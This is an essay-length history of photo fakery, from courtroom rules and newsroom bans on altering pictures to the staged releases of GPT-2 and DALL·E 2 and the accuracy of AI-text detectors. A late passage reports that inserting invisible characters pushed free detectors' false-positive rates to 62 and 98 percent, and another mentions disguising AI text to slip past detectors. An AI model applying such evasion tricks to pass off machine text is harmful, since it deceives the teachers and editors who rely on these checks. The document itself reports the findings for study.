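Courts had a working rule well before 1912. William Henry Fox Talbot, one of photography's inventors, suggested in the 1840s that a picture of stolen china might be used as evidence against the thief, and left it to lawyers to guess what a judge would say. According to Carter's *Ocular Proof* (2010), reports of challenged cases that mention photographs begin in the late 1850s in the United States, the early 1860s in Britain and the early twentieth century in Canada.

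American judges disagreed at first about what kind of evidence a photograph was. In 1882 the chief justice of Georgia admitted a picture of a murder victim's wound and wrote that no witness could be more impartial than the sun. Others objected that cameras distorted and that photographs were easy to manipulate. *The Similitude of the Wound* (Siegel, 2011) explains that by the end of the century, the formal doctrine treated a photograph like a map or a diagram, as an illustration that needed supporting testimony. *Photographs as Evidence* (Kenner, 1905), a lawyers' guide, also introduces the subject through maps, plans and models.

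Under the rule that followed, someone familiar with what a photograph depicts must testify that it is accurate. The legal historian Jennifer Mnookin points out in *Photographic Evidence* that this witness need not be the photographer.

Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, draws on a longer history by Mnookin to explain why judges chose this rule. They worried that a record that seemed perfect would be persuasive enough to take over the jury's role. They were also reluctant to accept evidence that seemed to prove itself without testimony. And they already had a procedure for diagrams that they could easily apply to photographs. Fear of forgery is not among these reasons, but the rule still protects courts against fakes because a forger also needs someone willing to lie under oath.

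The rule that a photograph could only illustrate a witness's testimony gave incomplete protection. Siegel notes that lawyers, juries and many judges often treated photographs as proof in their own right. Surveillance cameras later recorded events that no person had seen, so courts began admitting images on evidence that the recording process was reliable. This is known as the silent witness theory. Cheng thinks the older rule had things backwards, since people usually believed the witness because of the picture. If perfect fakes become easy to make, the older rule could make sense again. Cheng concludes that courts need no new rules for deepfakes, but American rule-makers are still considering whether they do.

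### Are recordings a backstop, or do they depend on norms?

The history also bears on a dispute about why people trust recordings. Rini (2019), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts from the fact that most of what people know comes from testimony, meaning what others tell them. One way recordings support this system is by correcting false testimony. In 1974, after months of denying that he knew of the Watergate cover-up, President Richard Nixon had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks.

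The second way is less visible, and Rini thinks it matters more. Anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have recorded it, and so has a reason to be honest and careful. Rini calls the two functions together an epistemic backstop. If deepfakes make recordings easy to dismiss, testimony may become less reliable, because lying becomes safer. Rini suspects that people give false accounts much less often than before recording became widespread, but she supports this conjecture with examples rather than measurements.

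Habgood-Coote disagrees with Rini about what makes a recording trustworthy. On his reading, she treats watching a video as close to seeing an event for oneself, so deepfakes would force viewers to trust the person who made the video. He replies that viewers have always relied on people as well as the camera. He compares a recording to a thermometer, which is informative only if people have designed, maintained and used it properly. Similarly, a news photograph is reliable because the people who take, edit and publish it follow shared norms and punish those who break them. A deceptive deepfake breaks these norms, as Appert's pictures did, and makes recordings somewhat less reliable without changing the kind of knowledge they provide.

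Habgood-Coote cites Tucher's research as evidence that norms can be repaired. American newspapers were full of altered pictures in the late nineteenth century, but no general collapse of trust followed. Photographers made "faker" an insult and built a profession around not faking pictures. Habgood-Coote suggests that people might do the same with "deepfake".

The history supports much of this. It shows that recordings were not always trustworthy before AI, and that people can change how they use a technology without changing the technology. But the norm that Tucher describes applied to people with a career to lose. A news photographer who faked a picture risked his reputation, and a serious newspaper risked losing its readers. Appert was selling propaganda to a public that had just lived through a civil war. The Washington souvenir shops sold fakes to customers who knew what they were buying,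 and the danger came from what one of those customers did afterwards. William Hope and the blackmailers of 1905 would not have cared about professional disapproval.

The norm also did not automatically extend to new media. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, when print reporters were already condemning fakes, filmmakers staged cavalry charges and used toy boats to represent naval battles. Even in newspapers, the norm took 20 to 30 years to arrive. If a norm against deceptive deepfakes took as long from December 2017, when deepfakes first drew wide public attention, it would arrive between 2037 and 2047. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, since there is no reason to expect the same number of years.

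A professional norm can still help people outside the profession, because it gives them a reason to trust some sources more than others. Someone who knows that one newspaper fires fakers and another employs them can judge a picture by where it appears. This works less well when the picture comes from a stranger, and it does little for the woman in a fake nude photograph. Habgood-Coote thinks that sexual and racist images do the most serious harm, and they need not fool anyone to do it.

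Two of Habgood-Coote's comparisons are also weaker than they look. Rini's argument concerns sound and video, while most of the historical fakes are still photographs. Nobody in 1900 could make a film of a real politician giving a speech that never took place, so those fakes did not test the backstop she describes. In 2023 he was also reassured that most deepfakes were crude and that good ones required skill and computing power. That has changed quickly, as Google's app for making digital doubles shows.

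### Slow spread, scandal and rivalry

No comparable society learned to fake photographs quickly, so these cases cannot measure how much the slow spread of the skill helped, but they show that it was not enough. The skill spread at much the same pace for everyone, yet only some people gained a defense. Courts had one by about 1900, and the better newspapers had one soon afterwards. Bereaved families were still buying spirit photographs in the 1920s, and no specific law protected women whose faces appeared in fake nudes. Defenses developed where somebody had both a reason to build them and the power to enforce them, as judges did over what a jury could see and editors did over what they printed.

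Scandals drew attention quickly but achieved little in these cases. Mumler's hearing led to alarmed newspaper columns but no new rule. The trafficker's portrait with Taft led to a Senate bill within the year, but the bill died. Professional rivalry worked more slowly but was more effective, because news photographers benefited from the norm every day, even when no fake was in the news. Judges needed neither scandal nor rivalry to adopt the courtroom rule, since they had borrowed it from an older way of handling drawings.

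The slow spread of news photography may still have helped by accident. Photographs became routine in daily newspapers only around 1900. By then print reporters had been arguing about faking for about fifteen years and had largely decided against it, so news photographers could adopt an existing standard. If photographs had filled the papers in 1885, when reporters were still publicly defending invented details, faking might have become normal in news photography before anyone organized against it. This is speculation, but it fits Tucher's dates.

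The cost of printing probably mattered too. Anyone who wanted a mass audience for a false photograph usually needed a newspaper or a postcard publisher, so a norm shared by relatively few people could cover much of what the public saw. Users of a video generator can post a fake without going through an editor, no matter how long the company delayed the generator's release.

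## Digital photo editing in the news, 1982 to 2024

Around 1980, computers began to replace the darkroom skill needed to alter photographs, but at first only large companies could afford them. In 1979, the Israeli company Scitex introduced a system for preparing color pages. An operator scanned in a photograph, moved or removed parts of it on a screen, and sent the result to be printed with no visible trace of the change. According to Reference for Business, Scitex charged $1.5 million for its best system and later offered a smaller one for $300,000. By October 1985, its customers included *Time*, *Newsweek* and the *Chicago Tribune*. Adobe's *Dreams from the Digital Darkroom* (2015) dates the first sale of Photoshop, the company's editing program for personal computers, to February 19, 1990. According to Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history*, the first version cost $895 and ran only on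 Apple's Macintosh.

This sequence was unplanned, but it resembles a staged release because publishers and printing firms could edit photos digitally years before most of their readers could. The usual dates give a lead time of eight years, from an altered *National Geographic* cover in February 1982 to Photoshop. The end date is approximate, because Pearson's *Charting New Directions*, a history of Adobe, mentions several rival editing programs on sale by 1988. Photoshop's $895 price also covered only the software. The photographer Jeff Schewe recalled paying $24,000 for a complete Macintosh system. That was still a bargain for professionals, since retouching on a $300,000 workstation had cost $20,000 to $30,000 a project and a single job covered the price. People with no professional use for the equipment probably gained wide access later in the 1990s, as computers and scanners became cheaper.

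High prices held back misuse while they lasted. *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, a late-1980s student article in Canada's Ryerson Review of Journalism, named cost as one reason publications had neither used nor misused photo-editing machines much. Operators charged $300 to $400 an hour, and one magazine paid $650 to remove the lip gloss from a senator's portrait. But hourly charges had halved in four years.

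### How publishers used the eight years

The *National Geographic* cover came from a horizontal photograph of a camel train in front of the Pyramids of Giza. Staff moved the pyramids closer together to fit the magazine's vertical format. In *How We Spot Altered Pictures*, Goldberg (2016), then the magazine's editor, wrote that "a deserved firestorm ensued" and that the staff learned their lesson.

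Evidence from the 1980s suggests that people were slow to respond to digital photo editing. When *National Geographic* published an altered photograph in 1982, the photographer complained, according to the Bronx Documentary Center. In 1984 the magazine's editor was still defending the change, saying it was as if the photographer had moved a few feet to one side. Fred Ritchin, a writer on photography, reported this defense in the *New York Times Magazine* and expected an outcry that would lead to labels on altered pictures. Photojournalists hardly responded, and Estes (2019), in *Reframe*, quotes Ritchin's recollection that the article drew three letters, including one from a literary agent who wanted to represent him and one from four men who had canceled their subscriptions to *National Geographic*.

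By the end of the decade the magazine had changed its policy. *Photographs that lie* (Lasica, 1989) quotes its associate art director, who promised that the staff would never again use the Scitex to move a pyramid or delete anything unpleasant. He said the staff had at first felt they must do whatever the machine could do, and had removed soda cans from park scenes. *Distorted Picture* (Ricchiardi, 2007) credits the new rules to a photography director who arrived in 1987. The change therefore took five to seven years.

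Other publishers acted after using the machines themselves. At the *Asbury Park Press* in New Jersey, an editor removed a man from a news photograph and filled the gap with a copy of the wall beside him, which led the paper to ban electronic tampering with news pictures. The *Orange County Register* turned the sky a smog-free blue in every outdoor photograph it ran of the 1984 Olympics, and its coverage won a Pulitzer Prize. By 1989 there was plenty of alarm, and the *Sacramento Bee*'s photography director told Lasica that photographs might no longer serve as a record of fact in three or four years.

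In 1990, while switching to digital processing, the American news agency Associated Press (AP) set the rule that lasted: staff could never change the content of a photograph. They could still crop it, lighten or darken parts of it as printers had always done in the darkroom, and remove dust and scratches. AP wrote in its memorandum, reprinted in Nieman Reports, that "the questions may be new, but the answers all come from old values". In November the National Press Photographers Association approved a statement that altering a photograph's content in any way that deceives the public is wrong. The association revised the statement in July 1991 and added it to its bylaws in June 1995, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*.

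The profession had a written rule within nine months of Photoshop's launch, before most people could edit a photograph at home. The eight years may not have made this possible. The older norm against faking had survived in newsrooms, and most newspapers already forbade retouching news photographs, so the AP only had to apply the norm to a new machine. An agency could have written the same memorandum in 1982. Publishers seem to have acted because they had the equipment in their own buildings. Ritchin's warning, which left six years to prepare, had little visible effect.

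In this rollout, unlike in most AI releases, the first people to get the capability were the ones whose conduct needed a rule, and their employers could send them one in a memo.

### Magazine covers and the failure of labels

The new rule covered news photographs but left other pictures to each publication's judgment. *Digital alteration of photographs in consumer magazines* (1991) drew on interviews with editors at 13 magazines. All the editors refused to alter news photographs digitally, but they disagreed about altering photographs for features and covers.

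Labels could have dealt with this gap. Norway's press council already required a montage logo on altered photographs, and in 1992 a committee at New York University proposed something similar for American publications. *Standards for Photography's Cutting Edge* (Boyle, 1992) lists the proposed categories, including "retouched" for cosmetic changes, "composite" for pictures with something added or removed, and "photo-opportunity" for events where officials restricted the photographer. Most of the 90 people at a conference on the plan agreed that readers needed labels, but they disagreed on definitions and on whether every picture should carry one. Michael Morse of the press photographers' association said that some newsmagazines already disclosed altered covers in a credit inside, but asked who checks.

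Two years later, *Time* put O. J. Simpson, the former football star accused of murder, on the cover of its June 27, 1994 issue. An illustrator had darkened his skin in the police photograph and blurred the outline of his face. The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For `Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994) reported the criticism that week. *Newsweek* had run the same photograph without the changes, so anyone at a newsstand could compare them. The Bronx Documentary Center's *OJ* adds that *Time* quietly replaced the newsstand copies with the unaltered image.

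In Time's *To Our Readers* (1994), the editor defended the cover picture as art. He conceded that the cover's only fault, if it had one, was that readers could not immediately tell it was an illustration, because the credit was on the contents page. But he did not think clearer labeling would end the debate, since "no single set of rules will ever cover all possible cases".

*Time* still printed such credits inside the magazine in March 2007, when its cover showed Ronald Reagan with a painted tear. *Newsweek* moved its credits onto the cover only after a 2005 issue that placed Martha Stewart's head on a model's body. In 1994, Ritchin designed a small icon to mark photographs that were not straightforward camera images. A few organizations adopted it, but he said it never really caught on. The Simpson cover had angered the public far more than the pyramids, but no common rule for covers followed.

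### Enforcement after scandal

The ban on altering news photographs depended for years on trust. In March 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* printed a picture from Iraq that its photographer Brian Walski had assembled from two frames taken seconds apart. An employee of another newspaper noticed that some Iraqis in the background appeared twice, and the *Times* fired Walski the day after publication. That September the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, posted a large set of newsroom policies. Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies* (2013) reproduces many of them, including one from the *Journal News* in New York that copies the AP's 1990 text almost word for word. The copying suggests that a rule can spread easily once somebody has written it, though the posting dates do not show when each newsroom adopted its policy.

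It was harder to check whether staff followed photo-editing rules than to write them. On August 5, 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, Reuters published a photograph by the freelancer Adnan Hajj of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air strike. Bloggers noticed that parts of the smoke were copies of other parts, then found a second picture in which one flare from an Israeli jet had been copied to make three. Hajj denied deliberately altering the first picture and said he had not altered the second at all.

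Reuters already prohibited what Hajj appeared to have done. Its editor-in-chief told The Independent that the rules had always explicitly made it a sacking offense. The failure was in supervision. EPUK's *Reuters reveal fallout of Hajj controversy* (2007) explains that the agency had let photographers in Lebanon bypass the Beirut office and send pictures straight to its global desk for faster distribution. Reuters stopped working with Hajj and withdrew all 920 of his photographs from its archive.

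In January, Reuters (2007) announced that it had dismissed its chief photographer for the Middle East and tightened its procedures so that only senior editors would handle sensitive images. Its new code turned the general prohibition into specific instructions that an editor could check. Photographers could not use the Photoshop tools that copy or paint over parts of an image, except to remove marks left by dust on the camera's sensor, and were to leave most editing to the picture desks.

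Three months later, the *Toledo Blade* in Ohio discovered that one of its photographers, Allan Detrich, had been altering his pictures for years. He had covered a college baseball team's first game since a fatal bus crash, and rival newspapers' pictures showed a pair of legs behind a banner where his showed only grass. The *Blade* reviewed 947 photographs he had submitted that year and found that he had clearly doctored 79 of them, usually to tidy the composition, though he had also added a basketball and a hockey puck. The paper traced his alterations back to 2002.

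Walski and Hajj left visible repetitions, and Detrich happened to stand beside other photographers. A skilled alteration of a scene that nobody else photographed would have been much harder to catch, so the scandals don't show how often photographers broke the rule. At a 2007 meeting of about 50 photographers and photo managers, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether they had worked with people who routinely crossed ethical lines.

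### From copied smoke to original files

Image forensics is the search for traces of tampering within an image. One of its simpler techniques is to look for repeated details, such as the smoke in Hajj's picture. An editing program's clone tool copies pixels from one part of a picture to another. The copied pixels match their surroundings in color and grain because they come from the same photograph, but the picture now contains the same detail twice.

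Software can look for that repetition. It divides the image into thousands of small overlapping squares, reduces each to a short numerical description, and compares the descriptions to find near-identical squares. One matching pair means little, since a clear sky contains many similar squares. But if someone has copied a plume of smoke 200 pixels to the right, hundreds of squares in the copy will match squares exactly 200 pixels to their left, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The method finds nothing if the forger takes material from a different photograph, and simple versions miss a copy that the forger has rotated or resized. *The Camera Never Lied* (Freiburg, 2025) lists this method, alongside examinations of lighting, shadows, perspective and file compression, among those of Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped to found the field.

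In 2007 the AP tested software from Farid, who was then at Dartmouth College, on old pictures it knew had been altered. The agency's director of photography told Ricchiardi that the software had worked in all but one case. But the AP received 2,000 to 3,000 pictures a day and needed almost instant answers, which the software could not give. Seventeen years after writing its rule, the AP still had no practical way to check every picture automatically. Farid expected an arms race with forgers who would use better tools to make better fakes.

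Reuters began working with the camera maker Canon on a way to authenticate images. Organizations with power over photographers had the easier option of asking for the file the camera had recorded. *National Geographic* came to require unprocessed files from photographers on assignment after a contributor's doctored picture fooled its editors in 2010.

World Press Photo, which runs a leading international photojournalism contest, produced the best figures on how such checks work. Campbell (2014) recounts in *The Integrity of the Image* that the contest changed its rules in 2009 to let juries ask for original files, and made the check compulsory for final-round pictures in 2014. British Journal of Photography's *Eight percent of final World Press Photo entries were manipulated and disqualified* links the stricter procedure to a dispute over the previous year's winner. Two analysts examined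 each entry separately and, according to All About Photo, aligned the original with the contest version on a screen and flipped between them.

Juries excluded 8 percent of the entries at that stage in 2014 and about 20 percent in 2015. Time's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* puts the share for 2016 at 16 percent. These totals include pictures with excessive darkening or lightening, on which juries' standards vary, so the figures for cloning are more useful. World Press Photo's *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016) reports that the jury excluded 12 of 100 entries for cloning in 2015 and 7 of 174 (4 percent) in 2016. Between the two contests, the organization published videos showing what it would reject.

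With so few cases, chance could explain part of the fall, and some photographers may have saved altered pictures for other outlets. Most of the clones were trivial, such as a removed spot of light, and the organization did not think the photographers meant to mislead the jury about what a picture showed. Still, in 2015 about one in eight finalists had broken a rule that the American profession had written down 25 years earlier.

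### The Princess of Wales photograph

By the 2010s, major news organizations no longer disputed the rule against adding or removing content in news pictures. Campbell obtained information from 45 professionals in 15 countries and found that they all treated such changes as unacceptable. In January 2014, the AP publicly dismissed the photographer Narciso Contreras for removing an object from one image, as British Journal of Photography's *Reuters maintains dogged silence on allegations of ‘staged images’* describes.

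On March 10, 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. Her absence from public life after surgery had set off rumors. The AP, Reuters, Agence France-Presse and Getty Images distributed the photograph and withdrew it the same day. The AP cited an inconsistency in the alignment of Princess Charlotte's left hand. The next day the princess apologized and said that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing.

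The agencies applied their existing rule to a powerful official source over changes that appeared to be minor. But they had published the picture before examining it closely enough, as Reuters had in 2006, so they withdrew it only after millions of people could have seen it. Withdrawing it could not remove the copies already online, and the news that someone had altered it encouraged further speculation about the princess's health.

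The table sets out what started each response and how long it took.

| Case | Trigger | Response | Time from trigger to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *National Geographic*, 1982 | Its own altered cover | Ban on moving or removing parts of a photograph | 5 to 7 years |
| AP, 1990 | Its switch to digital processing | Ban on changing content | During the switch |
| Press photographers' association, 1990 | New electronic editing tools | Statement against deceptive alteration | About 9 years from the pyramids cover, 9 months from Photoshop |
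| *Time*, 1994 | Darkened Simpson portrait | Replacement copies, but no common rule for covers | None |
| Kerry and Fonda, 2004 | Anonymous fake | Exposure of the fake, but no new rule on record here | None |
| Reuters, 2006 | Bloggers' discovery of copied smoke | Limits on specific tools and review by senior editors | 5½ months |
| World Press Photo, 2014 | Dispute over the 2013 winner | Compulsory checks of finalists' original files | About a year |
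| Princess of Wales, 2024 | Visible flaws in an official picture | Withdrawal under existing rules | Hours |

### Readers without a picture desk

In February 2004, as John Kerry was seeking the Democratic nomination for president, a faked photograph spread online that seemed to show him sharing a stage with Jane Fonda, an actress whom many veterans despised for her opposition to the Vietnam War. Someone outside any newsroom had merged two photographs taken a year apart and added a false AP credit. Anyone can type a credit line, but one from the AP is persuasive because the agency punishes fakery.

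Barrie (2025) recalls in *What the Photoshop Panic Should Have Taught Us About AI* that the picture also reached newspapers and cable television before it was exposed as a fake. Ken Light, who had taken the real photograph of Kerry, asked what would have happened if the fake had appeared two days before the general election.

Barrie compares this episode with one from July 2024, after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump. Someone used AI to alter a news photograph so that the Secret Service agents around him were smiling, and people who saw it speculated that the attack was fake. Barrie thinks the public had become no better at judging pictures in twenty years. She suggests that people who tried Photoshop may have stopped worrying because they found convincing fakes hard to make. She also blames schools for treating the critical study of images as an extra.

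The two famous fakes count against the idea that long familiarity with a tool is enough to protect people from being fooled. By 2024, Photoshop had been on sale for 34 years, and most people had seen retouched photos of celebrities and laughed at clumsy edits. The fakes don't show that people learned nothing, though, because those who recognized them left little record. Experiments that measure detection are better evidence of whether people learned.

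Some readers did not share the profession's standard. When the *Blade* exposed Detrich, several asked its editor what was wrong with changing a photograph in a newspaper. He replied that it was dishonest. His answer was based on what journalists owe their readers, and people sharing pictures with friends have not taken on that obligation.

Newsrooms are a favorable case for the acclimatization rationale. Most of the evidence comes from American newspapers and international agencies, and Campbell deliberately approached top-quality outlets, where fewer than half of the staff replied. These organizations already had a suitable rule, could dismiss people who broke it, and could demand the original file. Even so, regular checks came long after the written rule. As with photographs altered by hand, there is no comparison group, so nobody can say whether the eight years before the 1990 rule helped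 bring it about sooner.

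## The staged releases of GPT-2 and DALL·E 2

OpenAI deliberately slowed the release of two generators, the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Digital photo editing had also spread slowly, but that delay was unplanned and happened because the machines were expensive. OpenAI published its reasons and some of its test results during the releases, so they are among the best-documented cases for judging what a deliberate delay achieves.

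### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. The larger versions wrote more coherently, so the company published the smallest first and the rest over nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | None reported | The research paper |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
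| August | 774 million | 6.72 | A six-month report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A stronger detector |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's full report on the staged release of GPT-2, restated that the company wanted to study the risks of each model size before publishing the next and to give researchers and the public time to adjust.

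Four outside research groups worked with OpenAI, some on versions the public could not yet use. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University produced the credibility scores by asking people to rate GPT-2's news stories for clarity, accuracy and believability. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The largest model scored only 0.19 points above the next largest, and OpenAI cited this as a reason to release the largest model.

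A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, and found that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. The other two groups, at the Universities of Oregon and Texas, studied the model's biases and ways to detect its output.

OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse and found some people discussing it, but they showed little technical skill and had mostly lost interest by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media coverage of the February announcement, which had warned of misuse. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not observe what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

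### A detector that was 95 percent accurate

The detector published in November was based on RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyze text rather than write it. OpenAI trained it to distinguish GPT-2's output from text on human-written web pages. It recognized text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95 percent accuracy. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate.

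The difference matters because people write most text. Suppose a social network receives a million posts a day and software wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 of the artificial posts, but it would also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. At 99.9 percent, it would catch 9,990 artificial posts and wrongly flag 990 human ones.

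The 95 percent figure also depended on the detector having seen similar text in training. A language model picks each word from several likely candidates, and users can change how often it picks the less likely ones. In OpenAI's tests, some detectors trained on text produced with one setting did no better than chance on text produced with another. Training on text produced with a more varied method largely fixed this. However, the accuracy of OpenAI's earlier, simpler detector dropped to 76 percent when OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews. OpenAI concluded that detectors would need help from human judgment, public education and information about how a text had been written and posted.

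### Whether withholding the model slowed the defenders

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, decided against publishing his copy after talking to other researchers, but two master's students at Brown University published theirs. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no experience in language modeling and that the training would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. Anyone could generate text with the students' version through a free Google service. The public therefore had wide access to a model of GPT-2's full size in late August, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and more than two months before it released its own full-size model.

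MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that Vanya Cohen, one of the students, thought OpenAI had slowed research on countermeasures more than replication by withholding the model, because large language models were the best available tools for identifying text that the same models had written. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had found evidence for this point about detection when their fake-news generator, Grover, recognized its own writing better than other detectors did.

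OpenAI's results partly contradicted Cohen. A RoBERTa detector did better than a GPT-2 detector of the same size, so the best detector was not always the generator. From May onward, anyone could also train a detector on the sample texts that OpenAI had published from all four models. But those samples came from GPT-2 as OpenAI had trained it. Testing whether detectors would still work after a spammer had retrained the largest model required the model itself, and until August only OpenAI's partners and people with their own copies had it. Cohen's objection seems right for that kind of research.

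Others defended the staged release as a precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment that had got researchers debating when to publish risky work. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had done little for GPT-2, which was easy to replicate, but might give later projects an option they would not otherwise have considered. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

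OpenAI influenced other developers, including the Grover team and the AI company Hugging Face, which also held back their larger models. The last stage of the release, however, mostly served as practice. Nvidia had already trained a model of the same type more than five times as large, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that other developers had released larger models since August. It finished the schedule anyway to provide a complete test case of staged release.

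### What nine months bought

The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model produced research on how convincing its text was, a model-sharing agreement, a collection of sample texts and a detector that OpenAI considered too weak to use alone. Outsiders built GLTR, which highlights suspiciously predictable words and raised untrained readers' success at spotting artificial text from 54 to 72 percent. Most of this work helped AI researchers understand the problem but gave teachers and editors little they could use.

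Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, looked back at the release in *Import AI 375* (2024). He described OpenAI's staff at the time as "wild-eyed technologists" who had made very confident claims about AI policy. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right. Willison added that training a model like GPT-2 from scratch by then cost about $20.

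The GPT-2 detector was out of date by the time artificial text became a daily problem for many institutions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and two months later published a new detector for text from several companies' models. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the new detector was much more reliable than the old one on text from recent models. Yet on a test set of English texts, it recognized only 26 percent of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy.

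An audit two years later suggests that the 2019 approach had become unreliable. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages written by four recent AI models. One detector was a free RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text, which had the same general design as OpenAI's but may not have been the same program. Even at its most favorable settings, it wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 percent of human passages, depending on the genre.

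The commercial detectors in the audit were far better. Pangram, the best of them, wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2 percent of the AI ones. It also still worked on text rewritten by a program designed to disguise AI writing, while the other two commercial detectors performed worse on such text.

Two tests from 2026 support this result and show where detectors still fail. In June, the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 human passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly everything that AI models wrote from a simple request. But when Epoch gave the models five passages by a real author and asked them to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of the imitations overall, and about a quarter or more of those of scientific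 writing.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the newest general-purpose models had caught up with the specialized detectors. In a collection of more than 36,000 documents, Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each recognized 97 percent of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, but the independent tests had similar results. General-purpose models can also explain their verdicts, and one of them costs $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

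These results partly support what Cohen said in 2019. Large language models are now among the best detectors of artificial text, although a smaller specialized program can match them. The large models became good at this only recently. In the same tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly judged who had written a text only 55 percent of the time.

Texts that a person wrote and an AI model polished are still hard to classify. The best system that Desai and colleagues tested classified 81 percent of them correctly. People also disagree about how to label them, since some differ from the original by only a few words. Small changes to a text can also mislead free detectors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine of them to wrongly flag 1 percent of human documents, then made small changes to the documents. Inserting invisible characters raised the error rate of one popular detector,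 Binoculars, to 62 percent and another's to 98 percent.

### Schools and publishers after ChatGPT

Schools had much more than nine months of warning, since ChatGPT arrived three years and nine months after the GPT-2 announcement. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had already suggested that schools might have to track how students produced a text, such as how long they spent writing it, because detectors would not be reliable enough.

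Universities seem to have started building defenses in earnest only after ChatGPT came out, and many began with detectors. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reports that universities had embraced these tools, and that Turnitin, a company known for plagiarism software, had checked 65 million essays with its detector in three months. OpenAI was not ready either. When it launched its own detector in 2023, it had only preliminary guidance for teachers and was asking them what they were seeing in their classrooms.

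The detectors of 2023 could do harm by flagging human writing as AI-written. If AI had written 20 of 100 essays, OpenAI's classifier, at its published error rates, would have caught about five of them and wrongly flagged about seven of the other 80. A study from that year ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and they wrongly flagged 61 percent. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector, estimating that it could have mislabeled about 750 of the 75,000 papers students had submitted the year before.

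Universities are still abandoning AI detectors, although the best detectors have improved. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), a secondary roundup, quotes Yale and Cornell rejecting them and reports that Washington State University canceled its contract in February. Washington State had determined that a third of the AI cases before its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended without a finding of responsibility, because the detector's result was the only evidence.

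Some of the criticism is out of date. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) and *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) both cite the test on 91 essays without evidence that current detectors make the same mistakes. But the favorable audits did not include Turnitin's detector, which many universities use. A student facing expulsion also needs more than a score to argue against, even if the score is usually right.

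Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism software, wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. OpenAI suggested something similar in 2019, but most universities do not appear to do this yet. Goldbach describes research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE. The research drew on staff and students from at least 127 institutions. It found that a significant proportion of assessments were unsupervised, and that students could use AI to complete many of them to a high standard with little effort.

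A case from literary publishing suggests that editors had not settled on a method either, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. In May 2026, critics accused the author of a story entered for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. According to Desai and colleagues, *Granta*, a leading magazine that had published the story, investigated by asking Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, whether AI had written it. Many people mocked *Granta* for this. The author kept a clean record and won the prize. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months early, since the newest models can answer that question well.

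### DALL·E 2, from 200 users to open sign-up

DALL·E 2 generates images from written descriptions and can edit parts of an existing picture. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and added users in stages, so it could watch what people did and change the rules as it went. OpenAI could not do this with GPT-2, because people ran that model on their own machines.

OpenAI's dates for the DALL·E 2 rollout conflict. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022), published that September, includes a timeline in which the preview began in March with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, OpenAI was adding 1,000 users a week in April, and a paid beta opened in June. But the same post also says that the preview began in April. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) wrote on May 18 that it had begun "last month" and that OpenAI was only then starting to add up to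 1,000 people a week. The posts written at the time are more reliable, so the first two dates in the timeline are probably a month early. If the third is too, the beta opened in July.

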